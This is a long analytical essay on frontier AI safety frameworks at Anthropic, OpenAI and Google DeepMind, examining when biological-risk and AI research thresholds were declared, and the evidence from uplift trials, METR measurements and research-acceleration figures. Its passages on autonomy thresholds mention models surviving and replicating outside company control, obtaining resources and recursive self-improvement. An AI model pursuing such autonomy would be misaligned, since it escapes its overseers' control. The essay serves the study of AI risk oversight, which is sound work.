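The policies support only part of the commenter's account. Anthropic changed the threshold's number in March 2025 but did not make the threshold harder to reach. A model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would have crossed it under either version, and both required at least ASL-3 security, so the March revision cannot explain why Anthropic declared biology first. The commenter's wish concerns a more important change from October 2024, when Anthropic decided that the ability to do two-to-eight-hour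 tasks would no longer trigger stronger safeguards by itself.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, had a four-level category called Model Autonomy. A model reached Medium if it could reliably do professional work such as debugging code with little guidance. High required it to do original, open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, which would be a significant step towards self-improvement. Critical covered fully autonomous AI research and the ability to survive and replicate outside the company's control. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced Model Autonomy with AI Self-improvement.

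It is hard to say whether this change made High harder to reach. The old level concerned how difficult a model's work could be, while the new one concerns how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers. A model that needed frequent correction might meet only the new definition, and one that occasionally completed an impressive project might meet only the old one.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had separate biological levels for helping amateurs with known threats and helping experts with new ones. Its example for the lower of its two research levels was a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 the company replaced the biological levels with CBRN uplift level 1 and changed the research example to a twofold acceleration of AI progress. Algorithmic progress is only one part of AI progress, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but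 the change gives no sign that the company was moving the research level out of reach.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below its critical levels. Like the checkpoint Anthropic had removed two months earlier, they mark a stage below the level the company considers critical. They came too late to affect the 2025 declarations.

### Applying the old levels to the models of 2025

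Claude Opus 4 would probably have met Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test. Leading models in mid-2025 could complete software tasks near the short end of the two-to-eight-hour range about half the time, and the test required only one success in ten attempts. The model would have needed to pass three of the five placeholder tasks, and three of them were fairly ordinary work for a coding model of that year: adding the Flask feature, breaking into the vulnerable server and fine-tuning the open model.

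This result is only probable. The 7% calculation assumes that a model has a similar chance at every task. A model that always completed two tasks out of ten and never completed the other eight would have an average success rate of 20%, but ten attempts would not help it pass more than two. Anthropic had also warned that it would almost certainly change the tasks. By October 2024 it had replaced them with others that it considered a stronger test of the same level, according to its review of the policy's first year.

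Under the 2023 policy, then, Opus 4 might have needed ASL-3 protections for two reasons at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, might even have met the autonomy test first, though this is more speculative. Meeting the test would not have forced a declaration, because Anthropic allowed itself to pause training, conclude that the test was too conservative and write a new one.

An autonomy declaration would also not have been about AI research. Of the five tasks, only the fine-tuning job resembles what an AI researcher does. The others concern general programming and the skills a model would need to spread and obtain resources. Under the oldest version, biology might have been declared at the same time as autonomy or after it, but AI research would still have come later, because Anthropic had deferred it to ASL-4.

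The October 2024 checkpoint was closer to research and harder to apply. A model had to perform "a wide range" of two-to-eight-hour software tasks by itself, and the policy gave no pass mark. Opus 4 is about as likely to have done this as not. The checkpoint also carried weaker obligations than a capability threshold. Reaching it required Anthropic to run more tests and publish an update, but ASL-3 security was only an aim at that stage.

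If Anthropic had made the checkpoint a full threshold, as the forum commenter wished, it could not have shown that Opus 4, which was roughly at the checkpoint, was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic would therefore probably have made precautionary declarations for biology and AI research on the same day. Opus 4 already had ASL-3 protections, so its safeguards would have been almost the same, but biology would not have appeared to come first.

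OpenAI's case requires less guesswork because the company rated several models under its old framework. In September 2024, it rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN weapons and Low for Model Autonomy. In January 2025, o3-mini became its first model to reach Medium for autonomy. Biology therefore came first at OpenAI under the old wording too, by about four months. The comparison is imperfect because the Medium level for CBRN weapons concerned help to experts, and neither Medium rating was high enough to stop a release.

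OpenAI's old High level for autonomy would probably not have changed the order either. A High rating required the ability to do real-world machine-learning research, and OpenAI reported that o3-mini still did poorly on tests of it. Later models were better, but the company found no improvement on the relevant tasks when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Google DeepMind's 2024 wording would probably make no difference, because the company judged that Deep Think was unlikely to have reached even the twofold acceleration in its newer example.

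### Thresholds set with current models in mind

Anthropic expected something like the 2025 order from the start. In 2023, it wrote that it had focused on the sources of catastrophe that it thought most likely to arise first and could design reasonable tests for. It placed misuse at ASL-3 and AI research at ASL-4. It also knew that Claude 2 sometimes gave weapons information that was hard to find elsewhere, though too unreliably to be very dangerous. It saw a real risk that the next generation of models would qualify for ASL-3.

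The order of the declarations is therefore weak evidence about the order in which models gained the abilities. Anthropic already had an opinion about which danger was nearer when it chose the thresholds, so the thresholds partly reflect that opinion. Models could still have reached the AI research threshold first if they had stalled in biology or improved unexpectedly fast at research.

Revising thresholds later can strengthen the effect. Suppose a company starts with a biological and a research threshold, each ten points above its current model on some scale of difficulty, and its models gain one point a month in both fields. After eight months, the company reviews the thresholds. It still finds the biological one alarming and leaves it unchanged, but decides that reaching the research one would be harmless and raises it by ten points. The models cross the biological threshold in month 10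 and the research threshold in month 20, although they improved equally fast in both fields.

Anthropic's change of October 2024 resembles this example, except that the old test measured autonomy in general. The definition of AI R&D-4 fits the example less well. Anthropic wrote it seven months before releasing Opus 4 and kept it for nine months afterwards, while its models improved a great deal. The later revisions could not have influenced what the company declared in May 2025.

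Anthropic defends the change by saying it had come to understand the threats better. The 2023 policy offers some support for this, since it already judged that a model at the ASL-3 level of autonomy was unlikely to survive in the real world or overcome even simple security measures. If that judgement was right, the old test was a poor reason for expensive safeguards, and a threshold for automated research addressed a more serious danger. Anthropic also revised its higher biological threshold in 2026 to match the threat more closely, so it did not limit this kind of correction to AI research.

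That defence answers a charge of bad faith, but even a well-justified revision changes which threshold models reach first. The defence is less convincing for February 2026, when Anthropic's complaint about AI R&D-4 was that the threshold had become hard to rule out with confidence. That is a problem of measurement, and it doesn't make a model that can do a junior researcher's entire job any less dangerous.

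## How good was the evidence that 2025 models could help novices with biological weapons?

The capability-order explanation works only if the models of 2025 could give novices dangerous help. Most of the evidence came from written tests, on which the models often did better than experts. The evidence from laboratory work was much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025. Novices who could use the leading models, including Claude Opus 4, completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

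### Written tests

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the best-known written test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has about 300 difficult questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, many of them with images. In the version that Anthropic used, each question comes with several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no false ones. Experts averaged 22.1%. About three dozen experts took portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

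By early 2025, models had overtaken experts at answering virology questions. In a post for METR (2026), one of the organisers of the laboratory trial wrote that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI also tested its models on laboratory troubleshooting and set score thresholds at a percentile of experts' scores.

A percentile ranks a model against people but does not show how often the model is right. Suppose nine out of ten experts answer fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. A model that answers 40% correctly ranks above those experts but still gets most of the questions wrong. An expert may notice the wrong answers, but a novice often can't, as Hong and colleagues pointed out, and may not know what to ask next.

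The way a developer runs a test can also raise or lower the score. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent could find answers on the internet, which would raise its score without showing that it could solve the problems. But OpenAI also treated its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that its tests had missed.

OpenAI released o3 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet without declaring a higher biological risk level, although both models had beaten the expert average on the VCT. Anthropic considered the VCT saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the test to help rule out a risk. According to the post for METR, developers had until recently been able to treat scores below expert level as a sign that a model was safe. By 2025, models scored too high on most biology tests for developers to rely on that sign, but there was still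 no direct evidence that a novice could do anything new with a model's help.

The VCT was not designed to provide such evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

Novices also get less out of a model than its own score suggests. Hindustan Times reported that novices who took the VCT with the help of models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The comparison is rough, because the novices may have used older models, but they still beat the experts' average. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of a study by Zhang and colleagues, raises a related problem. In that study, access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks, all done on a computer, from 5% to 17%. This was a large relative gain, but the novices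 were still wrong about five times out of six.

### Planning trials and expert red-teaming

Anthropic argued that performance on a quiz was not enough, and that developers needed trials comparing people who used a model with people who used only the internet. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* covered seven developers and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic.

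For the trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would need to take.

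The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out CBRN-3.

The small groups make that caution reasonable. Anthropic reported each average as plus or minus 13 points. If this describes the spread among individual participants, and each group had nine people, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. A result of 2.53 can't reliably show whether a model's true factor is above or below 2.8.

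The upper mark, a factor of five, was impossible to reach. No plan can score more than 100%, and the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect adviser could have raised scores only by a factor of four. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two groups' scores, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Although the trial could help show that a model was safe, it could hardly have shown by these marks that one was dangerous.

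Anthropic ran several other biological tests on Opus 4 and on the two models it kept under ASL-2:

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
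| Second long virology task | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Planning trial | 2.8 acceptable, 5 significant risk | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

Opus 4 did especially well on the two long virology tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself with software tools, and it passed the rule-in mark on the first. It did no better than older models on the questions about biological weapons, though Anthropic considered the human grading of those answers unreliable. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation, and the company used the rest of the evidence to rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied on judgement as well as scores to separate the two models.

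The scores on the long tasks also overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic allowed five attempts and counted only the best one. For another biology test in the same system card, Anthropic preferred the average, since an attacker could not tell which of many answers was right. A novice would have the same difficulty on the long tasks.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models for three days, an exercise known as expert red-teaming. The exercise had no pass mark, and the specialists reported on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4 brought only some improvement. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the planning trial, too, every participant's plan had critical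 failures, with or without Claude.

Anthropic acknowledged that written trials were much weaker proxies for real situations, in which a person also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. The company was unsure how much tacit knowledge mattered. It used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from the results, and it funded longer studies of laboratory skill. Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined whether tests like these measured an amateur's chances of developing a weapon.

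The strongest result on a written task came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI checked the protocols' feasibility in a real laboratory, which is better evidence than a grader's opinion of a plan. But the result doesn't show whether novices could carry out the protocols themselves.

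### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues reported. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

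The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Both groups received four hours of general training, after which the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

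This design was close to what the developers' thresholds describe. Many participants had the basic technical background that Anthropic and OpenAI had in mind, and the control group had no chatbots, much like OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The models included Opus 4 and o3, which is closely related to ChatGPT agent.

The researchers decided before the trial that the main result would be how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered people, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference on any single task either.

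Some other results favoured the models. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, which 68.8% of the model group completed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. By the usual statistical standard, chance could explain this gap. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and less likely to be due to chance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

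Because so few people had finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, covers everything from a modest harm to more than a doubling, including no effect. They estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For completing the core sequence, the estimated factor was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

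Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models grew less convinced that the models helped, while those without them grew more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### What the result means for the declarations

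If written tests overstate practical help, developers may have declared the biological risk level before models could do what the threshold describes. The capability-order explanation would then be wrong about 2025, or at least premature. Biology would have come first because models reached worrying scores on biology tests before they did so on AI research tests. The order of those scores would match the order of real abilities only if both sets of tests overstated ability to about the same degree.

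The clearest objection to drawing this conclusion from the trial is that very few people in either group succeeded. There were four successes in the model group and five in the internet group, so two more in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% in the model group and 18.8% in the internet group. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence against a moderate one.

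The study is better evidence against a large effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems a fair reading. The upper ends of both intervals, 2.35 for the core sequence and 2.62 for a typical task, are below the factor of 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates to more than double, from 12% without models to 27% with them. According to the post for METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

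The comparison with Anthropic's limit of 2.8 is imperfect because an attack involves more than laboratory work. The trial provided the laboratory and materials, so it did not test what an attacker would have to do to get them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model doubled a novice's chance of planning an attack and obtaining what it required, and multiplied the chance of succeeding in the laboratory by 1.4. The overall factor would be 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, which reaches the limit even though the laboratory factor alone is only half of it.

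This matters more for Anthropic's threshold than for OpenAI's. Under the looser of Anthropic's two wordings of CBRN-3, good advice on planning and acquisition could be enough. OpenAI's High level requires that novices be able to create the threat, so a good plan is not enough if they fail in the laboratory. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against ChatGPT agent having reached High than against Opus 4 having reached CBRN-3.

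The trial may also have understated what a determined person could do. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. A real attacker might also spend months learning to use the models well, or use better tools built around them. But the evidence for this from inside the trial is weak, because people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check.

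The low completion rates also give some reason for concern, because five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core sequence without any AI. Under the developers' reasoning, a small increase in the number of capable people can matter. If 1,000 such novices tried, a completion rate of 6.6% would give 66 successes, and raising that rate by a factor of 1.32 would add about 21. But these people would have completed separate, simplified tasks, not made a weapon. Hong and colleagues warned against concluding from their results that a participant could carry out a whole project independently.

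The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had transformed what novices could do in a laboratory, but it does not rule out a modest improvement. The developers never settled whether a modest improvement counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. The capability-order explanation can hold for 2025 only if those words are interpreted generously, or if it relies on help with planning and acquisition, for which the evidence is better.

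### Reanalysis and newer models

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's records to find out where people with models had failed. They looked at a task that began with design choices on a computer, where a model ought to be most useful, and ended with hands-on work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials appeared to have requested the right ones, but many had also requested wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that 27 then used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method.

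So only 29 people had any chance of succeeding at the hands-on stage, and 12 of them did. That is 41%, compared with 21% when counting all 56. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protected the world from these models, because the models' bad advice was a large part of why people failed.

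This finding strengthens the case that biology was declared early, because the models of 2025 were making consequential mistakes on a problem that needed no laboratory skill. It is less reassuring about later models, because wrong answers stop being a barrier as models improve, while a lack of manual skill might remain one. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reported that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. They expected that future trials could find a larger benefit.

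According to Transformer, UK AISI had also reported that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with help from models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. These findings suggest that models give more practical help than the Active Site trial detected, but the novices' success shows uplift only if similar novices without models do worse.

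Anthropic's later system cards take a firmer position, treating the threshold for known (non-novel) chemical and biological weapons as reached. Anthropic now calls this threshold CB-1, and it covers much the same ground as CBRN-3 did in 2025. The published test results have moved in the same direction. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that the model scored 57.4% on the VCT, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the long virology tasks, the models Anthropic compared scored between 79% and 100%.

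Anthropic also ran a new trial in which people worked on a virology problem. The control group averaged 27%, and the highest average was 68%, from Mythos Preview working as an agent. That difference is about as large as the one between the control group and the Opus 4 group in 2025, though the tasks and grading may have differed too much to compare the two trials directly. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6, but 4.3 is still enough to matter if any one of those failures would stop an attack.

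These results make treating CB-1 as reached easier to defend than the 2025 declaration was, but they come from the same kinds of tests whose practical meaning the laboratory trial had put in doubt. No comparable randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. One reason is that such trials take much longer than the days or few weeks developers usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million, according to the post for METR. The post proposed running such trials about twice a year, separately from any particular release, to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what novices can do.

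## How far below the AI research thresholds were the models?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. This was almost eighteen months after it put Claude Opus 4 under stronger biological safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), from a newsletter that credits a bot as co-author, quotes the passage. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

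Anthropic wrote that it had decided "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and did not claim that any existing model had crossed the threshold. In a system card dated the day before, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

Both statements can be true. Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its whole research staff, but doubling the pace of progress also meets the 2026 threshold. Zinner pointed out that the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

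This declaration was a forecast about later models, whereas Anthropic's biological declaration of 2025 concerned a finished model. It is therefore weak evidence of how close earlier models had come to the AI research thresholds. Models' performance on research tasks and how much they sped up their users are better evidence.

### Tests of the 2025 models

Anthropic gave Opus 4 a set of small research problems with automatic scoring. One was to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic regarded a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of expert work, and Opus 4 averaged about threefold. The model could evidently do several hours of useful optimisation by itself. But Anthropic had already chosen the program, set speed as the goal and supplied a way to measure it, and a junior researcher often has to work out such things alone.

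OpenAI kept GPT-5, its main release of August 2025, below High for AI Self-improvement.

METR measures both companies' models on the same scale, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 101 minutes for Opus 4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the full correction applied to both models, their horizons would be about 81 and 171 minutes. With or without the correction, both horizons are shorter than half a working day.

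A model with a 50% chance of completing a 100-minute task could not have automated an entry-level researcher's job, which Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold required. An eight-hour day contains about five tasks of that length. If the chances are independent and nobody corrects the model's mistakes, it completes all five on about 3% of days (0.5^5). A research project lasts weeks or months, and a mistake in one step can spoil the later ones.

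The same model might still be a useful assistant. Suppose a researcher gives it a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, and spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result. The model fails half the time, and the researcher then does the whole task by hand. The average time is 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 minutes, a saving of 30%. If instructing and checking took more than 50 minutes, using the model would be slower than working without it.

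METR's randomised trial of July 2025 suggested that AI could slow experienced developers down considerably. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

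The trial is strong evidence that good test scores did not guarantee practical help, but it is weaker evidence about the declarations, because most of the developers in the trial used models older than Opus 4 and people who know a codebase very well have less to gain from an assistant. Still, a tool that slows experienced people down is far below OpenAI's High level.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and discussed the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, so AI may still have slowed them slightly. The true benefit was probably larger than the estimate, because some developers left out tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI.

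The 2025 result resembles that of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. In both fields, models did well on tests in 2025, but a randomised trial did not find a practical benefit. The trials were too different to compare directly, since one involved beginners in a laboratory and the other involved experts doing their own work. But they don't support the idea that models were clearly giving practical help in biology and not yet in AI research. Support for the capability-order explanation has to come instead from the fact that no test in 2025 showed a model anywhere near replacing a researcher.

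### OpenAI's research bugs and its research intern

By September 2026, it was much harder to say that models were far below the research thresholds. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that month, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) declared the Critical level for cybersecurity. In its tests for AI Self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from research work. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which was still below the indicative threshold for High.

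The set has only 41 bugs. If they were a random sample of the bugs that OpenAI's researchers meet, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 88%. Meeting an indicative threshold is also only a sign that a model may have reached a level, so a score just under it does not prove that the model is below High. And finding bugs is only one part of a research engineer's job, which includes building experiments and noticing when a result makes no sense. Still, Astra solved about four in five of these problems, which would make it valuable to a research team.

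Three days after it published the card, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's claim that its agents now did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

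This is puzzling, because High requires the same effect as giving every researcher one very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant would do about one day's work for each day the researcher worked. OpenAI's agents did three days' work in that time, so they were well past High by quantity alone.

The two statements are compatible if a day of the agents' work was worth less than a third of a day of such an engineer's work. It might have been worth less partly because an intern needs someone to define the task, while a good mid-career engineer can work out what needs doing from a vague problem. When agents are cheap, people also give them work they would never have paid an engineer to do, such as an extra test of an idea that will probably fail. People also have to supervise the agents. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving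 AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents' three days of work were worth 1.2 days of an engineer's work, and that the researcher spent a quarter of a day supervising them. The net gain would be 0.95 engineer-days, just under the one-day threshold for High. If supervision took a tenth of a day instead, the gain would be 1.1 engineer-days, above the threshold.

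The agents' work may also have been unevenly spread. OpenAI's High threshold concerns every researcher at the company, but the figure of three days of agent work for each human day is presumably an average. A few teams running thousands of agents could make that average high even if many researchers got much less help than an extra engineer would give them.

Both statements can therefore be true only if the agents' work was worth much less than its quantity suggests. OpenAI's definition of High doesn't include a way to measure that worth. In 2025, the company declared High in biology without definitive evidence. By that standard, it could reasonably have declared High in AI research in September 2026.

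### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

Anthropic's figures also show models doing a great deal of research work before the company declared any AI research level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

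Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these figures, and the company used its own models to rate who led the work. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not amount to automation. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led, and researchers may also have supplied the ideas for code that Claude wrote and then reviewed that code.

A large share of the code can go with a modest increase in the pace of research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding takes a fraction c of a researcher's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job becomes

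1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

times as fast. When coding takes half the time, a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding only doubles the pace. Deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and interpreting the results take as long as before.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much Anthropic's researchers had gained from AI, using the company's code output in the second quarter of 2026. He warned that the assumptions were his own and that colleagues at METR disagreed. One reader of his post considered the case in which work other than coding completely limits output. If that work took half of people's time before AI, and extra code could not substitute for it, code output could at most double, unless people also wrote code that did not help. Another reader described how easier coding let a team try more product ideas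 without finding good ones any more often. On that account, a rise in code output overstates the rise in progress.

The share of work that Claude led has a similar limit. If Claude had done its 26% with no human time, and people had done the rest at their usual speed, the same staff could have done about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with work that people led, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

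In its system cards that September, Anthropic described models that were useful but far from independent. On 1 September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was well below the ability of its researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. Three weeks later, it wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from being able to substitute for its researchers, and that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of research. According to Anthropic, outside tests of both models, including METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, agreed with these conclusions.

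In a May review of the risk report that Anthropic published in February, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about AI research, partly because the argument did not account for AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it. Thousands of supervised agents that save a little time on nearly every task could speed up a company's work more than a more independent system does, even if they can't replace anyone there.

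### How fast Anthropic was progressing

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's own data. The company gave it information about training and computing power, interviews with staff and the test scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported the main finding, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

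The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

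Something other than AI could have caused the faster pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, explained that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that none of these could account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up, though it considered this number very uncertain.

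AI's share of the speedup affects whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 1.18 times its old level, so AI has made Anthropic about 1.6 times (1.9/1.18) as fast as it would otherwise have been. By that comparison, one of the two in Anthropic's policy, METR's central estimates put the company clearly short of a doubling in October 2026, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include a doubling.

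The policy also compares progress with the fastest rate before AI contributed, and METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was 20% faster than the one METR used, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6 on this test too. METR also cautioned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check. But the index could also understate the eventual effect if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

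Staff reported much larger gains in informal internal polls on Slack. Users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had given about half that figure a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress. Under the formula for coding, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would be only about 1.85 times as fast.

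The company's researchers also told METR that AI mostly contributed by helping people and not yet by working alone, although there were signs that this might soon change. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, largely agreed. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much.

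In 2025, Anthropic defined its AI R&D-4 threshold as full automation of a junior researcher's job and the higher AI R&D-5 threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. By late 2026, the company was close to the higher threshold, though its models still worked mainly as assistants. The two thresholds were therefore not successive levels of a single capability, and how far a model was from replacing a researcher was a poor guide to how far it was from doubling the pace of progress.

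### From "less than a factor of 2" to a declaration

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the last weeks before the declaration:

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's statement about AI research |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators show acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 remains well below human researchers |
| 22 September | No sustained doubling of the pace due to AI |
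| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected models and its rate of progress |

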